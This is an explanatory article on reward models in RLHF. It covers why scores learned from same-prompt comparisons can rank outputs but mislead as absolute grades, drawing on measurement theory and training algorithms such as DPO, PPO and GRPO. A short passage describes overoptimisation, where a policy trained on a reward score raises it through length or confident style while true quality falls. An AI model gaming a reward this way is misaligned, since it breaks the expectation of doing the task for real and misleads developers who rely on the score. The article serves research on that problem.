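# Reward models as rankers and as graders: why a score can be good enough to train on but not to grade with

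## Ranking and grading with a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for better outputs. The prompt might be a question to a chatbot, a description of a picture or an instruction to a robot, and the output is the resulting answer, picture or movement. Most reward models learn from human preferences. Developers use them in place of human judges because training a modern AI system involves more outputs than people could judge.

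Developers use a reward model's scores for both ranking and grading. Ranking means ordering several outputs for the same prompt. Grading means treating the score as a measure of how good an output or a system is, regardless of what it is compared with. A teacher ranks two essays by saying which is better, and grades an essay by giving it 7 out of 10. A reward model can rank outputs well enough to produce useful training data and still give scores that are misleading as grades.

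### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of fitting language models to what people want. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2022. Engineers first teach a language model to answer questions instead of continuing a text. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The language model trained in this last step is called the policy.

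The recipe relies on preferences because nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct poem, but a reader can still say which of the two is better. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also much easier than writing a good one.

A pairwise judgement is a choice between two outputs shown together. In Anthropic's early labelling tool, workers talked with a model and chose between two possible replies. ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two answers side by side. The public site Arena lets visitors vote between two anonymous models or declare a tie, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures per request and records which one the user picks. In some tools, people also rate how much better the winner is on a scale of five or eight steps. The eight-step scale has no midpoint, so it doesn't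 allow ties. Developers usually discard these ratings and keep only which output won. The result is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output.

People can also rate a single output, say from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent". According to Lambert, common practice is to train on relative orderings and to keep ratings, where they exist, as supplementary information. Ratings may also be converted into pairs. The makers of UltraFeedback, a popular dataset in which a language model does the rating, paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one. A pair alone doesn't show whether the preferred answer was rated 5 or 3.

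Preference data doesn't record how good each answer is, which is easy to overlook. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a preference pair is often not correct in any general sense. It is only better than the alternatives, and all the answers compared may be right or all may be wrong. For example, comparing two dreadful essays produces the same kind of record as comparing two excellent ones.

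Training adjusts the reward model's scores until chosen outputs tend to score above rejected ones. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Once trained, the reward model can take a single output and return a pointwise score, which looks just like a grade. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, classifies reward models by the form of their output and recommends pointwise ones when each candidate needs a specific score.

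The form does not determine what the number means, however. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, reviewed scorers of robot behaviour and found that "reward" referred to very different quantities: the probability that a task is done, the share of it completed so far, or how one attempt compares with another. They write that a score learned from preferences is meaningful only for ordering items like those in the training comparisons. Even a single textbook can treat the score as both relative and absolute. Lambert describes the output of a standard reward model as the relative likelihood that a text would be the chosen one, and elsewhere sums up the same model with the question "How good is this whole answer?"

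Some scorers start from judgements of single outputs. An outcome reward model learns from answers labelled correct or incorrect, so its score has a fixed reference point. Developers also use general language models as judges, and the instructions determine whether the judge compares answers or grades a single one. One well-known prompt presents two answers and asks for a verdict of A, B or a tie. A prompt in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) asks for a grade instead. The judge sees one answer, decides whether it meets an acceptable standard and then scores it from 1 to 10, though it may not apply the same standard to every question.

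### What developers do with the order

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) groups the uses of reward models into data selection, policy training and the choice among a language model's outputs once it is in use.

A developer who needs preference pairs can sample several answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and label a high-scoring one as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected. Methods such as direct preference optimisation then train the policy on these pairs without using the reward model, so the developer can discard the scores once the pairs are labelled.

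Best-of-n works similarly at inference time. The policy generates n outputs for one prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. If the developer then trains the policy on the highest-scoring outputs, the procedure becomes rejection sampling. Lambert reports that rejection sampling usually uses 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

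Reinforcement learning relies more heavily on the score. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, the algorithm makes that answer more or less likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of batches or more. The size of the scores matters as well as their order, because it affects how far the policy moves. Liang and colleagues distinguish selection, which needs only the order of the candidates, from training, which exposes the reward model to a policy that optimises against it.

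All of these procedures can work from scores for one prompt at a time, but a small change can make them depend on comparing scores across prompts. In a worked example, Lambert scores four answers to each of five prompts and selects five answers in two ways. Taking the best answer to each prompt gives one answer per prompt. Taking the five highest scores overall gives two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, because the third prompt's second-best answer scores 0.7 and the fifth prompt's best answer scores only 0.6. The second method is pooled selection, which keeps the highest-scored outputs from a collection that spans many prompts. It improves the training data only if a score of 0.7 on one prompt indicates a better answer than 0.6 on another.

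The order within each prompt can't guarantee that. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise* that adding a constant to all scores for one prompt doesn't change its ranking but can change which outputs a pooled selection keeps. In Lambert's table, adding 0.2 to each of the fifth prompt's scores would lift its best answer into the top five, even though no answer had improved.

### One marker, two topics

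Human graders can have the same difficulty. A teacher might mark essays out of ten on two topics, the causes of the First World War and the case for school uniforms, and always prefer the better of any two essays on the same topic. But if the teacher knows a lot about the war and is hard to please on that topic, a war essay has to be outstanding to get a 7, while a uniforms essay only has to be competent.

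The judge ranks the essays on each topic perfectly, so the school can use the scores to award a prize for each topic. But no single pass mark will be right for both topics. If the school sets it at 6, a good essay on the war that scored 5 fails and a weak essay on uniforms that scored 6 passes. AI developers set this kind of pass mark when they keep every output above some score for a training set, or when they count a robot's attempt as a success if its score reaches a threshold.

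Suppose a teacher grades essays about the war more strictly than essays about uniforms. If one class writes about the war and another about uniforms, the second will probably get the higher average without writing any better. The comparison is fair if both classes write the same number of essays on each topic and the teacher's strictness shifts the scores on each topic by a fixed number of points, because both averages then shift by the same amount. Even then, a parent couldn't tell from the average whether either class writes well. Similarly, a leaderboard that ranks AI systems by average reward score can compare them fairly if they all answered the same prompts, but the averages don't show whether any system's answers are good.

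People also use scores to track progress, for instance by comparing this month's average with last month's. If the autumn essays were about the war and the spring essays about uniforms, the marks will rise even if nobody has learned anything. An AI company runs the same risk if it scores its chatbot's answers to whatever users ask each month, because the mix of questions changes. Using the same prompts each month removes that problem, though others may remain.

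*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compares reward models, which generate a training signal, with evaluation metrics, which monitor how well a system performs. Both take in an output and return a number for its quality, yet two largely separate research communities build them. Prominent tests such as RewardBench 2 measure how often a reward model picks out the best output, but not calibration, which is how closely a score matches the quality it is supposed to represent. A reward model that grades like the teacher above could therefore do very well on such a test.

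### Three possible causes

A score may fail as a grade because its scale has no common level. The teacher could rank the essays within every topic perfectly and still give the same number to essays of different quality on different topics. Marking more essays the same way would not help. The teacher would need an anchor, an item of known or agreed quality that fixes a point on the scale, such as a sample essay on each topic that the whole school regards as a 7. Liang and colleagues likewise hold that an absolute claim about a robot's progress depends on an anchor and a declared scale.

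A scorer may also be noisy or measure the wrong thing. Noise can come from the labels, because people disagree and sometimes have to compare nearly identical outputs. Measuring the wrong thing is harder to fix. Gehrmann lists length, a confident tone and style at the expense of content among the features that can raise a reward model's score without making an answer better. These errors harm ranking as well as grading, so they should show up in within-prompt accuracy, which is how often the scorer orders two outputs for the same prompt as the human labels do. An anchor doesn't fix them. For example, a teacher who favors long essays will still overrate them after agreeing on what a 7 looks like.

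Training on a score may also spoil it as a measure, even if it was a reasonable one at first. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are not interchangeable, partly because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Students who learn what pleases a particular teacher will get better marks from that teacher, but some of the gain will vanish under another marker. In AI, this is called overoptimisation, where training keeps raising the score while true quality stalls or falls. Keeping the prompts fixed does not prevent this, because training changes the outputs.

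These causes can occur together and make each other worse. A teacher may mark essays about the war strictly and favor long essays, and the class may have noticed the preference for length. The spring marks would then be wrong for several reasons, and comparing them with an outside examiner's marks would reveal the error but not its causes. The school would need to identify the causes before choosing a remedy, because buying sample essays, for example, would not correct a preference for length.

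Several kinds of evidence can separate them. Measurement theorists have worked out what comparisons can determine about a score, however many one collects. Anyone can inspect the training algorithms to check which properties of a score each one uses and whether grading needs others. Psychologists have asked people in laboratory studies to judge items one at a time and against each other. Researchers have audited released reward models and language-model judges for text by comparing their scores with human labels, both within prompts and across them, and similar audits exist for models that score generated images. Some controlled experiments vary what a scorer learns about the general level of each prompt while holding the rest of its training fixed. These experiments also test the opposite possibility, that raw scores already carry useful information from one prompt to another. Other experiments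 train a policy on a reward score while tracking an independent measure of quality. Engineers have also tried to build grades out of comparisons, by adding anchors or by other means, and their results indicate how much the comparisons lacked.

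## What comparisons can and cannot fix about a score

Some statements about temperature depend on the scale. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is warmer than a day at 10 degrees in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the first number is twice the second only in Celsius, since the Fahrenheit readings are 68 and 50. Measurement theorists study which conclusions remain true when the scale changes. Their results apply to reward models because comparisons between outputs leave some features of a score open, and a grade may depend on those features.

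### Four kinds of scale

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years, without agreeing, whether anyone can measure a sensation such as the loudness of a tone. The psychologist Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how freely you can change the numbers without losing the information they record.

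| Scale | What the numbers record | Permitted changes | Example | Statistics it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any relabelling that keeps different items different | Numbers on football shirts | Number of cases, most common value |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that preserves the order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Differences | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Mean, standard deviation |
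| Ratio | Ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | Coefficient of variation |

Each kind of scale also allows the statistics in the rows above it. The last column follows the rule that a statistic suits a scale only if the permitted changes to the scale do not change the conclusion the statistic supports. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates this with length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion about length should not depend on which one we use.

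Suppose two AI systems each answer two prompts. System A's answers score 1 and 9, and system B's score 4 and 5, so A has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5. If we replace every score with its square root, the four answers stay in the same order, but A's scores become 1 and 3, with a mean of 2, while B's become 2 and about 2.24, with a mean of about 2.12, which puts B ahead. If only the order of the scores carries meaning, the two sets of scores are equivalent, and there is no fact about which system has the higher average quality. On an interval scale, taking square roots is not permitted, and every permitted change multiplies A's half-point lead by a positive number, so A stays ahead.

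In this example, A's better answer scores 4 points higher than B's better answer (9 against 5), and A's worse answer scores 3 points lower than B's worse answer (1 against 4). A should rank above B only if the step from 5 to 9 is a larger difference in quality than the step from 1 to 4.

Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal data. Most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, and averaging scores on them often led to fruitful results, which Stevens called "a kind of pragmatic sanction". But such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, so one should draw conclusions from them cautiously.

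### The case against the rule

Many statisticians rejected even this. *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953) describes a retired professor who sells shirt numbers to college football teams from a vending machine. The numbers only identify players, so Stevens's rule forbids averaging them. When the freshmen complain that their numbers are too low, the professor consults a statistician, who averages them anyway. The machine's stock has a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, whereas the 1,600 numbers sold to the freshmen have a mean of 50.3. Random draws would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred, so somebody has probably tampered with the machine. The professor objects that one can't do arithmetic with football numbers, and the statistician replies that the arithmetic works regardless of what the numbers stand for.

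Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, made the objection more general by arguing that a scale type depends on the question and on what else one knows, so it is not a fixed attribute of data. In their example, guests at a reception received numbered tickets as they arrived, and number 126 won a raffle. One guest checked whether she held 126, which treats the number as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. A guest with ticket 56 realised that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order. Velleman and Wilkinson also repeated the statistician John Tukey's warning that real measurements are rarely perfect interval scales, and that treating slightly imperfect ones as mere rankings throws away much of the information in them.

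Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, defended Stevens. They argued that the statistician in the story draws a conclusion about the machine, not the players, namely how strongly its stock leans towards low numbers. This bias has the structure of an interval scale, because combining draws from two machines in equal parts gives a bias halfway between theirs, much as mixing equal volumes of water gives a temperature halfway between. The mean is therefore a permitted statistic for the statistician's question, and the story illustrates Stevens's rule instead of refuting it. Zand Scholten and Borsboom agree that one set of numbers can measure different properties on different scales, but they don't think this counts against the rule. Robinson (1965) had earlier blamed much of the criticism on a lack of clarity in Stevens's position.

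The defence works against Lord's story, but Velleman and Wilkinson are still right that nobody can tell the scale type by looking at a column of numbers. Both sides would treat a reward model in much the same way, by stating the property of interest, such as how good an answer is compared with answers to other prompts, and then checking whether anything connects the scores to that property. Velleman and Wilkinson quote the social scientist Louis Guttman, who thought researchers should stop asking for permission to use a statistic and instead specify a loss function, the quantity they minimise when they fit a model. Reward models have an explicit loss function, so one can work out exactly what that function determines about the scores.

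### Turning choices into scores

The idea of deriving a scale from choices is older than Stevens's classification. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered qualities that have no physical yardstick, such as the excellence of handwriting. Each time an observer looks at a specimen, they have a reaction, which Thurstone called the discriminal process, that places the specimen on a line from poor to excellent. The position varies from one viewing to the next, so each specimen has an average position, which is its scale value, and a spread around that average. When comparing two specimens, the observer prefers whichever lands higher on that occasion.

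If the variation follows a normal distribution, the law for two specimens a and b is

S_a − S_b = z · √(σ_a² + σ_b² − 2ρσ_aσ_b)

where S_a and S_b are the scale values, σ_a and σ_b are the spreads, and ρ is the correlation between the two reactions. The number z comes from the share of judgements that favour a. It is 0 if the observer chooses a half the time and 1 if the observer chooses a about 84% of the time. The law thus converts a proportion of choices into a distance, using the amount of variation as its unit.

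The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, replaces the normal distribution with a logistic one, which is easier to calculate with. In its original form each competitor has a positive strength u, and i beats j with probability u_i / (u_i + u_j). A team of strength 3 beats a team of strength 1 three times out of four. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength as the score r, which turns the formula into

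P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

for two outputs y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Training then looks for scores that make the observed choices likely. The textbook loss, as given by Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, is the average over all preference pairs of

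−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the chosen output and y_l the rejected one. A pair whose scores are equal contributes 0.69 to the average. If the chosen output leads by 1 point, the contribution falls to 0.31, and if it trails by 1 point, it rises to 1.31. Only the difference between the two scores enters the calculation.

### Why the prompt level stays open

Take any reward model r and build another, r′, by adding a number c(x) to every score for prompt x. The number may be different for each prompt and as large as one likes:

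r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two outputs to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The prompt shift cancels when we take the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The preference probability depends only on this difference, so r and r′ give the same probability for every pair and have the same loss on every dataset of same-prompt comparisons. As Zhao puts it, the zero level of the score is arbitrary for each prompt. Collecting more same-prompt pairs cannot determine that level, because r and r′ fit each new pair equally well.

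Suppose a reward model gives scores of 2 and 1 to two answers about cooking rice, and scores of 5 and 4 to two answers about filing a tax return. Both gaps are 1, so the model predicts that raters will choose the higher-scored answer in each pair 73% of the time. With a pass mark of 3, both tax answers pass and both rice answers fail. Subtracting 4 from the tax scores makes them 1 and 0. The predictions are still 73%, but all four answers fail, and the higher-scored rice answer outscores both tax answers. Adding 4 to the rice scores as well makes both rice answers pass while both tax answers still fail. All three sets of scores fit the preference data equally well.

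A score learned from comparisons doesn't quite fit Stevens's classification. Each of Stevens's scales allows a set of changes that apply to all items at once, but this score can be shifted by a different amount for each prompt. Within a prompt, the score has interval structure, and the model also fixes the unit, because doubling all the gaps would change the predicted probabilities. Across prompts, the score is not even ordinal, because these shifts can put any answer to one prompt above or below any answer to another.

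The usual test of a reward model, within-prompt accuracy, doesn't reveal the problem. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with scores of 101 and 100 on one prompt and 1 and 0 on another, where the preferred answer in each pair has the higher score. Within-prompt accuracy is perfect. But if one draws a preferred answer and a rejected answer independently from the two prompts, the preferred answer has the higher score in only three of the four combinations, because the preferred answer that scored 1 falls below the rejected answer that scored 100. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem because they wanted to use a threshold to label single answers as good or bad.

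### Chains of comparisons

Comparisons can place items on one scale if a chain of comparisons connects them. Suppose the members of two chess clubs play only within their own club. Each club can work out its own ratings, but adding 200 points to everyone in one club wouldn't change the prediction for any game they play, so ratings can't be compared across clubs. If one player then plays a few games at the other club, those games link the two sets of ratings, and even players who never meet can be compared.

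Comparisons determine finite scores in the Bradley–Terry model only if, however the competitors are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. The mathematician Lester Ford worked out this condition in 1957, and Hunter (2004), drawing on Ford, considers two ways it can fail. If nobody from one group ever faces anybody from the other, the results give no basis for rating the groups against each other. If the groups do meet but one wins every time, the fitted gap between them grows without limit, because a larger gap always fits the results slightly better. Even when the condition holds, one can add the same constant to every score without changing any of the probabilities, because this multiplies every strength by the same factor.

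Preference datasets for reward models usually fall far short of this condition. In a dataset of 50,000 prompts with two answers each and one comparison per prompt, each answer is compared with only one other. The answers therefore form 50,000 disconnected groups, each with its own free constant. Connecting them all would take at least 49,999 additional comparisons between answers to different prompts, and many more in practice because individual judgements are noisy. Having people compare ten answers per prompt instead of two would give more detail within each group but would not connect any of the groups.

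The Arena leaderboard uses the same formula but doesn't have this problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that the competitors there are whole language models. In the data it cites, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, which is over 26,000 per model. The same models are compared repeatedly on different prompts, so chains of comparisons connect all of them, although the resulting scale still has no absolute zero.

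The result of a chain of comparisons also depends on the formula that adds up its links. Crippa and Fedchenko (2024) proved that in models such as Bradley–Terry, the comparisons determine a ranking if and only if they connect all the items. Under a weaker assumption, strong stochastic transitivity, connected comparisons may determine only part of the ranking. Roughly, this assumption says that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, C beats B 70% of the time and C beats D 65% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model converts these shares into gaps of 0.41, 0.85 and 0.62. A is then 0.41 above B and D is 0.23 above B, so A ranks above D. Under strong stochastic transitivity alone, the same results are consistent with either order of A and D. Bridges between prompts would therefore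 give a common scale only to the extent that the formula describes how people choose.

### Why the levels need not be random

The proof shows that the loss doesn't determine the prompt level, yet a trained reward model always produces one. That level comes from the way neural networks generalise. Sun and colleagues compare this to predicting the strength of a sports team that hasn't played yet. An analyst can learn from other teams' results how strength depends on factors such as funding and players, then apply the same relationship to the new team. In a reward model, a list of numbers called an embedding represents each prompt and output. A network with one shared set of parameters turns every embedding into a score, so what it learns from answers about rice also affects its scores for answers about taxes.

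For example, suppose a linear scorer adds up three terms: one for the number of factual errors in an answer, one for its length, and one for whether the prompt is about tax. The tax term is the same for both answers in every pair, so it cancels, and the comparisons provide no information about its weight. That weight depends instead on the starting values and other details of training. The error term doesn't cancel when one answer in a pair has more errors than the other. If raters consistently prefer answers with fewer errors, the scorer might learn to subtract 1 point per error. The error term is then 0 and −1 for rice answers with no errors and one error, and −4 and −5 for tax answers with four and five errors. The tax answers get lower values because they contain more errors, even though no rater ever compared a rice answer with a tax answer.

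The length term can have the opposite effect. If most comparisons come from requests for advice, where raters prefer detailed answers, the scorer will learn to reward length. Because it uses the same parameters for every prompt, it will also reward length where length doesn't matter. It will then give low scores to every answer to a question such as "What is the capital of Peru?", including the correct one-word answer.

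Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model based on a neural network approaches the true reward up to an additive constant as the number of comparisons grows. The proof works by showing that the network predicts preference probabilities accurately, in a setting that allows comparisons between different prompts. If every training pair instead compares two responses to the same prompt, accurate predictions guarantee only accurate differences between responses to the same prompt, and the constant can differ for every prompt. Whether the score levels are still useful in practice is a question for experiments, some of which have found that they carry information.

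### What a gap measures

Within a prompt the data do constrain the gap between two scores, but a large gap need not mean a large difference in quality. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that a rater chooses y₁. The gap is a measure of how consistently raters choose one output over the other.

If two copies of a good answer differ only by a spelling mistake in the first word, nearly everyone will notice and prefer the clean copy. If 95% do, the score gap is 2.94. If two pieces of medical advice differ because one recommends a dangerous dose, but most raters don't recognise the danger, perhaps only 60% will choose the safe advice, which gives a gap of 0.41. The spelling mistake therefore produces a gap about seven times as large as the dangerous dose does. The gap also grows faster as agreement approaches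 100%. A rise from 99% to 99.9%, which is only nine more votes in a thousand, increases it from 4.6 to 6.9.

Real datasets often have just one vote per pair, so the network pools similar pairs to estimate how consistently one kind of answer beats another. A spelling mistake that makes an answer lose almost every comparison will get a large penalty, however little it matters.

Gaps between scores measure differences in quality only under an additional assumption. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by supposing that every output has a true value and that each rater sees this value with some personal bias. The difference between a rater's biases for two outputs must follow the same logistic distribution for all prompts and outputs. The gap then measures the difference in true value in a fixed unit, set by how much raters disagree.

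Thurstone saw early on that the amount of disagreement can vary. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, considers three specimens of increasing excellence, where the spreads in people's judgments are in the proportions 2, 3 and 4.5. In those units, the second specimen is 2 above the first, and the third is 3 above the second. Observers choose the better specimen 71% of the time in both comparisons, because greater disagreement about the third specimen offsets the larger difference. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these two comparisons would give equal gaps, although the second gap is one and a half times the first.

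The same thing can happen between prompts. Suppose two answers to a factual question differ in quality by 2 units, and so do two poems on a given theme, but raters disagree four times as much about the poems. The formula then gives a gap of 2 for the factual answers, so 88% of raters choose the better one, and a gap of 0.5 for the poems, so only 62% do. Subtracting each prompt's average score would remove the prompt shifts but leave this difference in units.

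### The view that only order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that much of this is harmless for training. A developer uses a reward model to find better outputs, so the scores only have to put outputs in the right order. For any two prompt–output pairs, they require that

(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) · (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0

where r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one. The product is positive when both differences have the same sign. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency. A reward model that satisfies it may stretch or squeeze the true reward in any way that preserves the order, which is exactly the freedom of Stevens's ordinal scale. It doesn't need to predict how many raters will prefer an output, only which one is better.

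On this view, the Bradley–Terry loss is one option among several. Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier that takes one output at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, with the log-odds of winning as the reward. This method produces a pointwise score without any subtraction, but it doesn't solve the problem of prompt levels. Every pair has one winner and one loser, so a classifier that fits its labels well will predict an average win probability of about one half on every prompt, whether the answers are all excellent or all dreadful.

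The argument assumes that each output has a single true value, which rules out circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also assumes that raters are fairly reliable. Sun and colleagues prove that a scorer that nearly always agrees with the labels will usually agree with the true order too, but their bound requires raters to be right on most pairs. If ε, the error parameter in the bound, is 0.05, raters must choose the better output about 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. In the paper's illustrative calculations, raters label 67% to 84% of pairs correctly.

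The requirement also covers outputs for different prompts, which same-prompt labels can't enforce. The scorer for rice and tax answers could satisfy every label and still rank answers to one prompt wrongly against answers to the other. That error would harm pooled selection but not best-of-n. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt, and they also tested comparisons between prompts.

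Finally, the method that uses the reward must depend only on order. Sun and colleagues name settings such as sampling-based optimisation, which includes best-of-n. The argument doesn't extend to every method that maximises an average. Suppose systems A and B from the earlier example are policies that each give their two answers with equal probability. An algorithm that maximises the average score will choose A with the original scores and B with their square roots, although both sets of scores are perfectly order-consistent.

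## What training uses from a score and what grading uses

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of the scores for that prompt, but this matters only if the level is used. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask which changes to a reward leave the data the same and which leave a later use of the reward the same. An ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves that use the same.

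Three properties of a score matter here. The order shows which of two outputs is better. The unit is how much quality one point stands for. The level is where a prompt's scores lie on the whole scale. A prompt shift changes only the level.

### Methods that use only the order

Suppose a reward model gives four answers to a prompt the scores 9, 4, 3.9 and 2. To make a preference pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a developer labels the first answer as chosen and the last as rejected. Scores of 0.3 and 0.2 for those two answers would have produced the same pair. In the loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived for a single pair, the reward model's scores don't appear at all:

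−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy, usually a copy from before this training began, and β is a positive number that controls how far π may move from π_ref. The formula treats the pair with scores of 9 and 2 the same as a pair with scores of 4 and 3.9. The size of the difference matters only if developers add a rule that uses it, such as discarding pairs whose scores differ by less than half a point.

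The finished policy can itself serve as a reward model, with β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as its score. The level of this score does not measure quality. Because the policy's probabilities for all answers to a prompt add up to 1, the average of exp(score/β) over the reference policy's answers is exactly 1 for every prompt, whether those answers are excellent or dreadful. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a score of this form can match any Bradley–Terry reward up to a prompt shift, so DPO loses no information from the comparisons.

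Best-of-n uses even less of the order, because only the top output matters. In one set-up in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), each round of training began with 2,048 prompts and 32 answers to each. The reward model scored every answer, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one for each prompt. The reward model can confuse the 20th and 21st best answers without doing any harm, but it spoils a prompt's training example if it puts a bad answer on top.

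### Policy gradients

Reinforcement learning uses the numbers themselves. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, nudge the policy towards each sampled output by an amount proportional to its score. For one prompt, the expected update is

E[r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make output y more likely. Adding a prompt shift c(x) to every score adds this term to the expected update:

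c(x) · E[∇ log π(y | x)] = c(x) · Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = c(x) · Σ ∇π(y | x) = c(x) · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible outputs. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so the policy can't make every output more likely at once. A bonus that all outputs share therefore has no effect on average.

Adding a constant to every score does change individual updates. Take a policy with one parameter that gives two answers with equal probability, where each update is the score times the gradient of the sampled answer's log-probability. That gradient is 0.5 for the first answer and −0.5 for the second. With scores of 2 and 1, a single update is either 1 or −0.5, which averages 0.25. If we add 100 to both scores, the average is still 0.25, but a single update is either 51 or −50.5. Learning would be very erratic, because each update would push the policy hard toward whichever answer it happened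 to sample.

Developers therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical score for the prompt. In PPO, long the standard algorithm for RLHF, a second network of about the same size as the policy estimates the baseline. RLOO avoids the second network by sampling several outputs per prompt and subtracting from each score the average score of the others. A prompt shift changes the score and that average equally, so it cancels in every update.

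The unit of the scores still affects training. Doubling every score doubles every update, just as doubling the learning rate would. If the unit varies between prompts, those with larger gaps between scores have more influence on the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair of outputs correctly can still make training extremely slow if it separates their scores very little.

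### Training with a penalty for drifting

Most RLHF training also penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the reference policy's. The best possible policy for this objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A prompt shift multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), so it cancels.

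The unit of the scores doesn't cancel, so changing it changes the best policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, the better one scores 1 point more, and β is 1. The best policy then gives the better answer 73% of the time. If we double the scores, it does so 88% of the time. Halving β has the same effect, so a developer who finds that the policy drifts too far can compensate for the overall unit by raising β.

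A single β can't correct for score units that differ between prompts. The two factual answers and the two poems in the earlier example differed equally in quality but had score gaps of 2 and 0.5. With β at 0.5 and a reference policy that gives the two answers to each prompt equally often, the best policy gives the better factual answer 98% of the time and the better poem 73%.

### Group-relative training

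Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the unit as well. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper way to train a mathematical language model, since it needs no second network for the baseline. The policy answers each question many times (64 in that work), and the algorithm converts each score r_i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

G is the number of outputs in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their scores. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

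Suppose eight answers score 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2, so the advantages are −1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 1 and 2. If another prompt's answers score 120, 140, 140, 140, 150, 150, 170 and 190, the advantages are the same. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this way of computing advantages suits reward models, because they are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

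GRPO still uses more than the order, because the spacing of the scores within a group also matters. Three answers that score 1, 2 and 3 get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the best answer scores 9 instead of 3, the advantages become −0.84, −0.56 and 1.40. The middle answer is still second best, but training now makes it less likely instead of leaving it alone. To rely on order alone, *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators on win rates. A second model compares every pair of images in the group, and the share of comparisons that an image wins replaces its score. One reason for the change is that dividing by a small standard deviation can exaggerate trivial gaps between scores.

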